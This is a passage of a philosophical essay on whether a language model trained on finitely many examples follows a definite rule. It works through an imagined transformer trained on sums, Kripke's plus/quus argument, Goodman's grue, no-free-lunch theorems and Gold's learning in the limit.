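# Finite training and the rules a language model follows

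## Rules, training records and what "determined" can mean

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers collect a large but finite set of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its continuations resemble those in the set. The makers do not write down the rules the program follows. People then use the model on inputs that are not in the examples.

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, agreeing on those examples but differing elsewhere. This raises the causal question of what determines a model's behaviour on a new input. It also raises the philosophical question of what, if anything, makes it true that the model follows one of these rules rather than another that fits equally well. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the philosophical question about schoolchildren learning to count in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In 1982, Saul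 Kripke used Wittgenstein's remarks to build a sceptical argument that there are no facts about what anyone means.

### Training a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe such a network as layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a numerical weight. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function and passes the result on. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and the last layer gives the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To write a sentence, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again. The dominant design for language models is the transformer.

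Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. The training software takes a stretch of text from the examples and computes the loss, which is higher when the network gave less probability to the actual next token. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. For example, if the text is "2+2=4" and the network gives "4" a probability of 0.10 after "2+2=", the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. An optimiser then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. If the probability of "4" rises to 0.12, the loss falls to about 2.12. The software repeats this over millions or billions of examples. It calculates the loss by comparing predictions with the tokens in the text, without checking them against a rule of arithmetic or any other rule.

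Chatbots go through further stages of training. Millière and Buckner describe pretraining as next-token prediction over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. Posttraining continues on a smaller set of prompts with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, which shifts the weights towards the kind of answer people preferred. Human feedback therefore consists of a finite number of episodes, each of which changes the weights a little. The *training record* is the finite set of examples and feedback episodes from which training computes the weights. The *learning procedure* is everything else that shapes the result: the architecture, the objective, the optimiser, the order of the examples and the random seed that fixes the starting weights.

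A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes this for agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with tools. Their weights are usually fixed at deployment and rarely, if ever, change afterwards. The paper's remedy is to store lessons in an external memory that the agent can search, which changes the text the model receives but not the weights. When providers do update a deployed model, the interval is weeks to months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

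*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) covers some exceptions, methods that change a model's parameters while it is in use. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model edit its own weights, and tested it partly by having it repair a damaged copy of itself. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thinks the paper may come to be seen as a turning point. Such methods lengthen a model's history, but at any moment its weights are still the product of finitely many examples, feedback episodes and edits.

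### The adding model

The training record of a commercial chatbot is too large and varied to reason about in detail, so a small imaginary example helps. The adding model is a small transformer trained from scratch on 50,000 correct sums such as "48+7=55", in which both numbers have at most 20 digits. Similar models have been trained in practice. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) describes a network of about 63 million parameters trained on 500,000 addition problems, with two to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. For some of those problems, the researchers drew each number's length first and then its digits. Suppose the adding model's sums were generated the same way.

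This record covers a tiny fraction of addition. There are 10²⁰ whole numbers of at most 20 digits, and so 10⁴⁰ ordered pairs of them. Fifty thousand sums cover at most 5 pairs in every 10³⁶, and ten trillion would cover at most one in 10²⁷. Even some one-digit sums will probably be missing. If all lengths are equally likely, about 125 of the 50,000 sums involve two one-digit numbers, and because some of those repeat, they will probably leave out about 28 of the 100 possible pairs. Ordinary text also covers a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, far more than trillions of words could cover, although most of those strings are gibberish that nobody will ever type.

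An unseen input is one that is not in the training record, and almost every input is unseen. Millière and Buckner distinguish interpolation, where a new case is sufficiently similar to the training examples, from extrapolation, where training offers little or no support. A missing sum of two 17-digit numbers looks like interpolation, and a sum with a 21-digit number looks like extrapolation. But the distinction relies on "an appropriate notion of similarity", and a list of sums does not define one. The largest 20-digit number and the smallest 21-digit number differ by only one, yet they have no digit in common when written out, and the larger has a position that was empty in every number the model had to add in training.

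The ordinary sum of 100,000,000,000,000,000,000, which has 21 digits, and 1 is 100,000,000,000,000,000,001. But all of the adding model's 50,000 examples also fit the rule "add the last twenty digits of each number and ignore anything further left", which gives 1. They also fit the rule "give the sum if both numbers have at most 20 digits, and otherwise 5", which is similar to the rule that Kripke named "quus". Rules that agree with the expected one on the whole record but differ somewhere else are called *deviant rules*. They can differ from addition on shorter numbers too, even if only at a single pair of three-digit numbers that wasn't in the examples.

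### Conforming to a rule, stating it, following it

The word "should" in that question presupposes a rule by which the model can be judged, and a model can be related to a rule in several ways.

To conform to a rule is to give the outputs that the rule requires, for whatever reason. A planet conforms to the physical laws that describe its orbit, but, as Hahn and Chater (1998) point out in *Understanding "Rules"*, it does not use those laws to guide its motion. Yamada (2010) notes in *Rule Following* that any action conforms to infinitely many rules of the form "if C, do A", since C can be any condition that is true at the time. People who sweat in the heat conform to the rule "sweat when hot", but nobody would say that they follow it.

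A written recipe states a rule even if nobody ever follows it. Engineers can also write a rule down and then build it into a neural network. For *ALTA* (2024), researchers wrote an addition program by hand and compiled it into the weights of a transformer, which then gave the right sum for every tested pair of numbers from 1 to 50 digits long. The rule existed as text before the network did. Nobody wrote a rule for the adding model, and whether training has produced something inside it that amounts to a statement of one is a question about its mechanism.

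A pupil who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is in a different position from both the planet and the recipe. If the rule is "add 2", then 10 is correct and 11 is a mistake, even if the pupil writes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses the same series to explain what it is for a step to accord with a rule. A planet that strays from its predicted orbit has made no mistake, and astronomers revise the prediction. *Following* a rule, in the sense used here, is being in a state that makes that rule the standard by which one's outputs are correct or mistaken. So one can follow a rule and fail to conform to it. In Yamada's example, someone follows the rule to take a pill every six hours but takes one every five because their watch runs fast.

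Philosophers disagree about what such a state requires. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, held that a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. He imagined two schools in Denmark teaching English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. For Hahn and Chater, it is enough that the best explanation of the behaviour appeals to an internal representation of the rule, which may be wholly unconscious. The adding model outputs only digits, so it cannot state a rule and therefore follows none by Quine's condition. Under Hahn and Chater's condition, whether it follows a rule depends on what it represents internally. The definition in terms of a standard is compatible with either condition because it leaves open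 what sort of state could set the standard.

The pupil's past answers do not reveal this state, whatever it is. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2n, where n is the position in the series. It also fits 2n + c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) for every value of c, because the added term is zero at the first four positions. The fifth number is 10 if c = 0 and 34 if c = 1. The pupil in Wittgenstein's example does well at adding 2 in exercises up to 1000. When he is told to go on, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and protests that he went on in the same way.

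### Three senses of "determined"

Whether the adding model's history determines what it does with 21 digits depends on what "determines" means, even though nothing else formed the model. Wittgenstein made a similar point about the remark that an algebraic formula determines the steps one takes with it. The word can describe people, whose training leads them all to work out the same value of y from y = x². It can also describe the formula, which is the kind that yields one y for each x, unlike y ≠ x². We need to distinguish three claims about a trained model.

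"Determined" can mean that the record alone entails the answer. That would require every function that fits the record to give the same output for the new input, which never happens. Let f be any function that fits all 50,000 sums, and let x be a pair of numbers outside the record. Let g equal f everywhere except at x, where it gives f(x) + 1. Then g also fits all 50,000 sums. Adding x to the record rules out at least one of the two functions, but the same construction works for every pair that is still missing.

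Another claim is that the record and the learning procedure together cause the answer. Training applies the learning procedure A, including its random seed, to the record D to compute the weights w = A(D). The trained network then computes an output F(w, x) for each input x. If the software always picks the most probable token and the computer runs without faults, the answer to our 21-digit sum is settled when training stops, before anyone types the question. So this claim is true of the adding model, although the entailment claim is false. The procedure determines which of the functions that fit the record the network learns, through its tendency to produce some of them and not others (its inductive bias).

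Experiments with small transformers support this. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a model trained on sums of up to 7 digits failed at 8. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports more than 98 per cent accuracy at 100 digits after training on up to 40, with a suitable way of encoding positions and formatting the sums. But this success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the examples alone determined the result, reordering them would make no difference. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (Patriota, 2024) cites a result closer to the adding model: training on 20-digit numbers gave about 99 per cent accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits, once the designers had marked each digit with its position in its number. An adding model built that way would probably get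 our sum right, but one built differently from the same 50,000 examples might not.

The remaining claim is that the history makes one rule the standard of correctness. Suppose the trained model outputs 1. This is wrong by the standard of its engineers, who wanted addition. Whether it is wrong by the model's own standard depends on which rule the model follows. The output is a mistake if that rule is addition, but correct if it is the rule about the last twenty digits. The causal explanation of how these weights turned this input into a 1 is the same in both cases, so it doesn't settle which rule the model follows. The ordinary sum wouldn't have settled this either, because it conforms to addition and also to all the rules that diverge from addition at 22 digits.

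Wittgenstein illustrates the gap with a sign-post. Someone might explain the connection between the sign and a walker's steps by saying that the walker has been trained to react to it in a certain way. Wittgenstein replies that this is "only to give a causal connexion", which explains how people came to go by the sign but not what going by it consists in. He adds that there must be a regular use of sign-posts, a custom. Other philosophers think the right kind of causal history can set a standard. Whether training sets one for the adding model is therefore an open question. It would be hasty to reject the claim because the training record doesn't entail a rule, or to accept it because training causes everything the model does.

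### Epistemic and constitutive underdetermination

"The record underdetermines the rule" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an observer can't tell from the evidence which rule the model follows (*epistemic underdetermination*), or that the facts themselves don't make it true that the model follows one rule rather than another (*constitutive underdetermination*). Nobody knows what, if anything, Shakespeare ate on the morning he finished *Hamlet*, but there is a fact about it. There is no fact about what Hamlet ate on the morning of the duel, because the play doesn't specify it and nothing outside the play could settle it.

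Someone who has seen only the 50,000 sums does not know what the adding model will output for a 21-digit number, but can find out by running it. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a philosophy teacher's blog post, observes that schools and chip makers also rely on testing, and that the assurance they get is good enough in practice even though it does not answer the sceptic. But one still needs the rule to tell which outputs are mistakes, however many one collects.

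Ginsborg's *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020) explains how one influential reading of Wittgenstein gets from the epistemic problem to the constitutive one. At first, the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 seems to show only that we cannot be sure which rule another person has in mind. Then the teacher looks back at what "+2" meant in the original order and finds nothing that specifies the step after 1000, 1866 or any other number. Words such as "write the next number but one" do not help, because they too could have had a deviant meaning. The problem then no longer seems to be one person's ignorance of another's mind. Ginsborg accepts neither this reading nor that of John McDowell and Barry Stroud, who think Wittgenstein is exposing a false picture that makes rule-following seem problematic. On their reading, people who take part in a practice such as counting by twos can know perfectly well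 which rule is in force.

As the Stanford entry explains, Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker perfect memory and access to every fact about their mind and behaviour that might be relevant. If the speaker still cannot produce a fact that makes their rule addition, that is supposed to be because no such fact exists. Most commentators therefore read the argument as constitutive, meaning that it concerns what the facts are, although Ginsborg has defended an epistemological reading.

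In the human case this access is a fiction. For the adding model much of it is real, because its engineers can keep the whole training record, the seed and every weight, and can compute the output for any sum the network has room to process. Even so, the weights may have a structure that nobody has understood yet, and the facts that determine which rule the model follows may lie outside the network, in what its makers selected it for or in how people use and correct it. The engineers can therefore know what the model will output and still be unsure whether the output 1 is a mistake.

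## Kripke's sceptical argument

Kripke's sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) centres on a paradox from section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein writes there that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any action fits some reading of the rule. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 obeys "+2" if that means "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". But the same action breaks the rule on another reading, so there would be neither accord nor conflict.

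Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke" and did not endorse it himself. Most early critics thought it wasn't Wittgenstein's. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls that they accused Kripke of neglecting the remarks straight after the paradox, where Wittgenstein traces it to a mistaken assumption. Weir (2007), in *Kripke's Second Paragraph of Philosophical Investigations 201*, replies that Kripke's reading can accommodate those remarks. Many philosophers soon set aside the question of whose argument it was and tried to solve the problem.

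### Plus and quus

Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. (For most of us the real limit is higher, but everyone has done only finitely many sums, so there is a limit somewhere.) They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic objects that they should have said 5, because by "plus" and "+" they have always meant a different function. Kripke named it quus, or quaddition, and wrote it with the sign ⊕:

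x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The two functions agree when both numbers are below 57, so 40 ⊕ 16 is 56 and 56 ⊕ 56 is 112. The first line of the definition does not apply to 68 ⊕ 57, so the result is 5. Since this person has never added a number larger than 56, every correct sum they have done fits quus as well as it fits addition.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is the correct answer to "68 + 57". It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and metalinguistically correct if "+", as this person uses it, stands for addition. The sceptic questions only whether the answer is metalinguistically correct. *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a student who buys textbooks for $68 and $57 and says "57 + 68 = 5, so I owe $5". The equation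 is false if the student means addition by "+", but true if the student means quus, in which case the student would need another sign to work out the bill.

Kripke concedes that the suggestion is wild, but it isn't logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact must make it false. The same problem arises for words that have nothing to do with numbers. Kripke invents the word "tabair", which means a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair found there. If someone has never been to the Eiffel Tower, their past use of "table" fits both the ordinary meaning and "tabair".

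The sceptic asks what "plus" meant in the past so that the two speakers have shared words in which to state the problem. They would have none if "plus" might mean quus today. But if nothing settled what "plus" meant yesterday, then by the same reasoning nothing settles what it means today.

### The premises

We can set the argument out like this:

1. If a person means addition by "plus", some fact makes it so.
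2. That fact must single out addition, and exclude quus and every other function that differs from addition anywhere.
3. That fact must also show why the person ought to answer 125, or what justifies the answer.
4. No fact about the person's behaviour, mind or social history does both.
5. So the person does not mean addition by "plus".

The first premise is hard to deny. People could have used "+" for quaddition, just as they could have written numbers in base 2, and something must distinguish us from those people.

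Kripke supports premise 4 by elimination. Past answers fit both functions. Even if there is a special feeling of meaning addition, no one could work out from it what to say in a new case. People can apply a mental image in more than one way. Addition is the simpler function, which might help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but doesn't explain what the fact is. Kripke also considers what the speaker is disposed to answer, a machine that embodies the function, an abstract meaning that the mind grasps, and a primitive state of meaning addition that consists in nothing else. He calls the last proposal "desperate" because it leaves the state mysterious.

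Kripke's argument works by elimination, so it depends on whether its list of candidates is complete and each rejection is sound. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, thinks nobody can seriously dispute the points about past use and inner experience. He regards the rejection of dispositions as much more controversial, and much of the later literature has concentrated on it.

The conclusion applies to every speaker and every word. Kripke calls it "insane and intolerable". He then offers a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf, which accepts that there are no facts about what speakers mean and tries to save our talk of meaning by appealing to the linguistic community.

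### Full knowledge, and a dissent

Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker full access, including to whatever introspection reveals. *The meaning paradox* (2020), a lecture handout, uses this to distinguish Kripke from Quine, who had argued from observable behaviour that translation is indeterminate. A critic can reply to Quine that speakers know by introspection what they mean, but Kripke's sceptic has already taken introspection into account.

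Kripke says that even an omniscient God would find nothing to determine whether I meant plus or quus, then calls this reference to God "merely a dramatic device". Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, explains how the device works. If I mean addition, then unlimited access to the facts would let me justify the answer 125. Such access wouldn't let me justify it, so I don't mean addition. We can then drop the talk of access and justification, which leaves the claim that no fact makes my meaning addition.

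The version about justification needs an extra assumption, that a truth about meaning could not escape someone who had all the relevant evidence. Ginsborg asks why we should grant this, since failing to justify a belief doesn't usually show that there is no fact for the belief to be about. Miller replies, following Crispin Wright, that the assumption has to hold only for meaning, not for all facts. He compares meaning to humour, where it would be very odd to suppose that something was funny in a way nobody could ever detect. The assumption seems reasonable for people, who can ordinarily say what they mean without investigating themselves. I see less reason to make it for a neural network, whose states might represent something that nobody could recognise even with access to every weight. So the plain form of the argument is safer for the adding model.

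Ginsborg rejects this whole way of reading Kripke. In *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (Ginsborg, 2024), she argues that the threat to meaning comes from ignorance. Miller sets out her reading in steps that resemble Descartes' argument about dreaming:

- I cannot justify the claim that I meant addition, so I do not know that I did.
- So I do not know that 125 accords with my earlier uses of "+".
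- To mean something by a sign, I must know how I ought to use it to accord with my earlier uses.
- So I mean nothing by "+".

She thinks this argument is stronger, because an opponent of the usual version can simply reply that meaning addition is a basic fact. Miller answers that this reply isn't so easy, because its defender has to explain how people can know immediately what they mean when what they mean also depends on what they go on to do. For example, if someone confidently starts answering 5 whenever the numbers are above some threshold, we have strong reason to say that they never meant addition. I think Miller is also right about the text. Kripke says that the challenge "is not really an epistemological one", and he uses God's failure to find an answer as a reason to conclude that there is no fact about what someone means.

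Ginsborg believes the sceptic can be answered. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (Ginsborg, 2011), she imagines a child who has learned to count by twos from examples. The child says "42" after "40" and insists that 42 belongs there, but can't state a rule. If people can know how to go on in this way, they can know that 125 fits their earlier answers without first establishing what they meant.

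Her reading changes what the argument would show about the adding model. The model probably doesn't know how it ought to use "+". If so, her third step implies, without relying on quus, that the model means nothing by the sign. The usual reading leaves open whether a system without such knowledge could still have a rule.

### The two conditions

Premise 2 is the extensionality condition. Whatever makes "plus" mean addition must determine the correct answer in every case, including 125 for 68 + 57. It must therefore rule out quus and every other function that differs from addition, even one that differs only above a trillion. Most philosophers accept this condition, since a word with no correct or incorrect uses would be meaningless. The condition is still demanding, because there are infinitely many cases and the speaker is finite.

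There is much less agreement about premise 3, the normativity condition. Kripke's remarks about it express different demands. He says that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive", but he also speaks of justification and of directions for what to do.

Boghossian takes the normativity of meaning to be just the fact that words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to everything else. The condition is then that one should be able to read a word's correct uses off whatever gives it its meaning. Colin McGinn had suggested that the condition is about meaning the same thing at different times, but Boghossian objects that almost any theory of meaning, however crazy, would then satisfy it.

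Other philosophers understand the condition as a claim about obligation. As *Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports, Daniel Whiting defends the view that meaning something by a word gives one an obligation not to apply it incorrectly, although other considerations can override that obligation. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, and Boghossian himself in later work, deny that meaning is normative in this sense. They can accept that some uses are correct and others incorrect while denying that anything follows about what one ought to do. Similarly, a grading scheme can sort eggs into large and medium without creating any obligation. Verheggen takes a middle position, on which meaning has essential implications for what one should do given certain aims.

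This dispute matters less for the adding model than it might seem, because following a rule requires only a standard of correctness, which both sides can accept. Any candidate fact must still explain why one output is correct and another is a mistake, but it need not explain how a network could have duties.

*Rule-Following II* (Reiland 2024) gives a further reading of Kripke, on which a word's meaning must guide speakers and make their use of the word rational from their own point of view. This requirement is much harder for a machine to meet, if it applies to machines at all.

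### Rules for applying rules

One possible reply is that people learn addition from a general instruction, not a list of answers. Kripke imagines this instruction as "engraved on my mind as on a slate". It says to count out a heap of marbles for each number, push the heaps together and count them all. With 68 and 57 marbles the result is 125, so the instruction seems to exclude quus.

But it does so only if "count" means count. Suppose that to *quount* a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. A person who has joined only smaller heaps has done nothing to show whether they meant counting or quounting. They might add that the count is independent of how the heap was made. The sceptic will then ask whether by "independent" they meant independence or what the handout calls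 "quondependence".

The method that children learn at school doesn't solve the problem. It tells them to add the digits in each column and carry into the next column to the left, but "the next column" could mean the next column only up to the twentieth. More explicit wording would exclude this reading, but each added word would have its own finite history of use. According to the slides, many people also mean addition without being able to state any such method, so their meaning can't consist in a statement of the method.

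Unspoken rules face the same difficulty. Boghossian explains that a thought about how to use "+" can help fix the sign's meaning only if something has already fixed the content of the thought. McGinn doubted that the argument applied to thoughts, because he saw no way for someone to misuse a word of their own mental language. Boghossian replies that if a mental symbol means green, it applies correctly to green things and not to others, and the sceptic can ask what makes it mean green.

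Writing the rule down for a language model does not answer the sceptic. Engineers could put a definition of addition in the training data, or a user could type one before a sum. The definition might greatly improve the outputs, perhaps even make them all correct. But it is a finite string of tokens, and its effect depends on weights that training computed from other finite strings. If a chatbot prints "I added the two numbers", that is another string, and the sceptic can ask what "added" means in it.

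### Hume on induction and Goodman on "grue"

The argument resembles older puzzles about the gap between past and future. David Hume asked what entitles us to expect that bread, which has nourished us so far, will nourish us tomorrow. Kripke himself draws the comparison, in which Hume questioned the link between a past event and a future one, and Kripke's sceptic questions the link between what someone meant in the past and what they do now. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds it strange that Kripke calls the problem the most radical and original in the history of scepticism while comparing it to the work of Hume, Goodman, Quine and perhaps Berkeley.

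Hume's problem differs from Kripke's in that it allows that there is a fact about tomorrow's bread, which anyone can discover by waiting and eating it. Waiting doesn't settle whether the speaker means plus or quus, because if they say 125 tomorrow, the sceptic will say that they have misapplied quus.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle is closer. Something is *grue* if it is green before a certain time t and blue from then on. Before t, every green emerald examined also counts as grue. "All emeralds are green" predicts that they will be green after t, and "all emeralds are grue" predicts that they will be blue. Both fit the observations, so the puzzle is why we trust the first. According to Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Goodman thought that nobody could answer Hume's original problem and that nobody needed to. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of deductive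 inference. The remaining task for induction is to find the right rules, and "grue" shows how hard that is.

Goodman assumes that we know what "green" and "grue" mean, and asks which of them we may use for prediction. *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* describes how Kripke turns the example into a question about meaning. Perhaps I always meant grue by "green", in which case I should now apply the word to the sky and not to the grass. Goodman's solution is that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in far more past predictions. That does not help here, because if "green" meant grue all along, those predictions were about grue.

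Goodman's kind of problem is whether 50,000 correct sums are good evidence that the adding model will add 21-digit numbers. Running the model on such numbers would settle that question, but it would not solve Kripke's problem.

### The argument for the adding model

Suppose that the model gives the ordinary sum for 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 + 1. The sceptic says that it should have output 5, because it follows a quus-like rule that gives 5 whenever a number has more than 20 digits. The model's engineers can cite the training log and the weights in reply, but Kripke's sceptic already grants them access to that evidence and asks which fact excludes the quus-like rule.

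Premise 1 applies if we say that the model follows addition, since something would have to make that true. Premise 2 applies in full, both to numbers the network can process and to numbers too long for it. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Boghossian's remark that the sceptical argument relies only on features of content, not on anything about what has the content. The argument should therefore apply to anything with content, including machines.

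Premise 3 carries over only in part. The demand for a standard of correctness still applies, but the demand for guidance probably doesn't, for a reason that Reiland gives about people. Speaking is usually an intentional action, so we can ask what guides the speaker. But representing something can't always be an intentional action, because intentional action already requires representation. At the most basic level, then, people represent things without consulting a rule. Reiland concludes that how a mind represents tables rather than tabairs is a separate problem from what words mean, and that objections based on guidance have no force against mental representation. If the adding model has content at all, that content is presumably unguided too.

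For premise 4, this makes some of Kripke's candidates irrelevant, since there is little reason to think that a small network has an inner feeling of meaning addition or once gave itself directions. But it makes others more plausible. Kripke rejects dispositions partly because they can't guide or justify anyone's answers. Without that objection, only his objections about infinite cases and mistakes remain.

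We should also react differently to the conclusion when it is about a model. When it is about ourselves, we can hardly believe it, so we assume that some premise is false. The adding model, though, might merely conform to addition over some range of inputs, so it is not absurd to conclude that nothing makes addition its rule. Still, anyone who accepts the argument for models but rejects it for people has to name a fact about people that models lack, and show that this fact excludes quus.

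### Kinds of answer

A *straight* answer names a fact that makes addition the rule. A *sceptical* answer, such as the one Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, concedes that there is no such fact and explains why it is still legitimate to say that people mean addition. Each of the main proposals faces its own difficulty when applied to the adding model.

| Kind of answer | What would make addition the model's rule | What a defender must supply |
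|---|---|---|
| Dispositions | What the model would output for every input, whether or not anyone runs it | A way to count some of those outputs as mistakes, and an answer for sums too long to process |
| Mechanism | The algorithm that the network carries out | A way to tell that algorithm from its rivals, and a malfunction from normal working, without assuming addition |
| Selection | What training reinforced | A reason to say that training selected for adding, when a deviant rule would have had the same loss |
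| Inheritance | What "+" means in human use | An account of how a model takes over that meaning along with the sign |
| Interpretation | The best overall account of what the model does | A standard for "best" that favours addition and is more than our own preference |
| Communal correction | The practice of the people who use and correct the model | An explanation of how finitely many corrections bear on sums that nobody has checked |
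| Irreducible meaning | A basic fact that consists in no others | Some account of which systems have such facts, and how anyone could tell |

Hattiangadi, whose view Verheggen summarises, defends an answer of the irreducible kind. She argues that there could be a world physically just like ours in which our duplicates, the "quadders", mean quaddition by "+". If she is right, the engineers couldn't deduce the model's rule from the log and the weights, even if they also knew every physical fact about the people who built it.

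## What the learning procedure adds to the record

Whatever the right answer to Kripke's sceptic is, the trained adding model outputs something for a 21-digit sum. The 50,000 examples only partly explain why it gives that output and not another, and the learning procedure explains the rest. A case small enough to count shows how much the procedure has to contribute.

### Counting the functions that fit

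There are 2⁵ = 32 strings of five bits. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each string, so there are 2³² such functions, a little over four billion. If the training record gives the labels of 20 strings, a function that fits must match those labels but can assign either value to each of the other 12 strings. So 2¹² = 4,096 functions fit.

Of the functions that fit, 2,048 output 1 for the unseen string 10110 and 2,048 output 0. A 21st example would halve the number of functions that fit, but those left would still split evenly on each of the other 11 unseen strings. Only one function fits once the record contains all 32 strings, and then no unseen strings remain to predict.

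*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general form. With n possible inputs and k possible labels, there are kⁿ functions, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ of them still fit after m examples. If we start by treating all functions as equally probable, the ones that fit remain equally probable, so we learn nothing about the label of any unseen input.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems extend this counting to learning algorithms. They show that all algorithms make the same average number of errors on inputs outside the training record, if we average over every possible target function and count each equally. In the five-bit case, the average is 6 errors on the 12 unseen strings, whether we use a neural network, copy the label of the most similar string in the record, or toss a coin. If an algorithm gets all 12 right for one target, it gets all 12 wrong for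 the target that has the same labels on the 20 training examples and the opposite labels on the unseen strings.

The result depends on counting the targets equally. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every target function. One vector represents the algorithm, and the other represents the world by listing the probability of each target given the record. The better the two vectors line up, the better the algorithm generalises. If every target is equally probable, no algorithm lines up with the world better than any other. Wolpert also treats two scientists with different methods as two learning algorithms, and finds no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

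In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption behind these theorems misguided, and absurd for real situations. Counting all Boolean functions equally amounts to assuming that someone tossed a fair coin for each label, so the labels in the record carry no information about the rest. This strong assumption is surely false for most things people try to learn. But even without it, the record alone doesn't determine the remaining labels. Rathmanner and Hutter's own argument that learning works also assumes that the learner picks the simplest theory that fits and that environments tend to have structure.

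### Fewer candidates

Suppose we know that a string's label depends only on how many of its five bits are 1. That number lies between 0 and 5, so there are 2⁶ = 64 candidate functions before training starts. Six examples, one for each number, leave exactly one candidate, and the labels of the other 26 strings follow by logic. But even the 20 examples might not be enough, because if they don't include 11111, the only string with five 1s, at least two functions will still fit.

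The same trick works for sums. Suppose the answer must have the form ax + by + c for some fixed a, b and c. Then 0 + 0 = 0 gives c = 0, 1 + 0 = 1 gives a = 1, and 0 + 1 = 1 gives b = 1. These three examples determine infinitely many answers, including 125 for 68 + 57. Quus doesn't have this form, so the restriction excludes it before any examples are given.

A transformer's architecture restricts the candidates much less than this. A transformer can learn to print 5 whenever a number has more than 20 digits. Its inductive bias is mostly a preference among many possible functions, some of which training reaches far more readily than others. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a Bayesian statistician supplies a preference in advance, as a prior probability for each function, while a frequentist supplies it along the way by choosing which hypotheses to test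 next.

Nobody writes down the preference in a neural network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of a deep-learning system as the architecture, the data, the task, and a learning rule together with its starting weights. Engineers can inspect all of them. Simon and colleagues think complexity is the obstacle to a theory, because the components interact over many updates in ways that are hard to predict.

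### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold introduced a framework in which a learner receives an endless sequence of examples and names a hypothesis after each one. The learner identifies the target *in the limit* if it eventually names a correct hypothesis and never changes it afterward.

One way to do this is to list candidate functions and always name the earliest one that fits all the examples so far. Suppose addition is number 40 on the list, after 39 deviant rules that each differ from addition at some pair of numbers. Once the examples include such a pair for each deviant rule, the learner names addition and stays with it. This requires that addition is on the list, that a program can compute every listed function for every input, and that every pair of numbers eventually turns up in the examples. The method can't cover all computable functions at once, because no program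 can list exactly those that give an answer for every input.

The method works just as well for quus. If the examples come from quus and quus is on the list, the learner will eventually settle on it, whatever the order of the list. At any finite stage, however, the learner's answer depends heavily on that order. For example, if no number in the record is above 56, and addition and quus are the only listed functions that fit, the learner names whichever comes first.

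The learner also can't determine when it has reached the right rule, since a rule that has fitted a million examples may fail on the next. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) contrasts Gold's identification in the limit with his stricter notion of finite identification, where the learner has to stop after finitely many examples with the right answer. The adding model's training stops after 50,000 sums, which is like stopping at one point in Gold's endless sequence. A guarantee about the limit doesn't determine which rule the learner holds at that point.

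### Symmetries that settle longer lists

Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, start from Kripke's quus and ask when a function's behaviour on short lists determines its behaviour on long ones. Suppose a function f turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. If f is reversal, it turns [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2]. But f might instead be a quus-like function that reverses two-element lists and leaves longer ones unchanged, in which case it returns [2, 4, 3].

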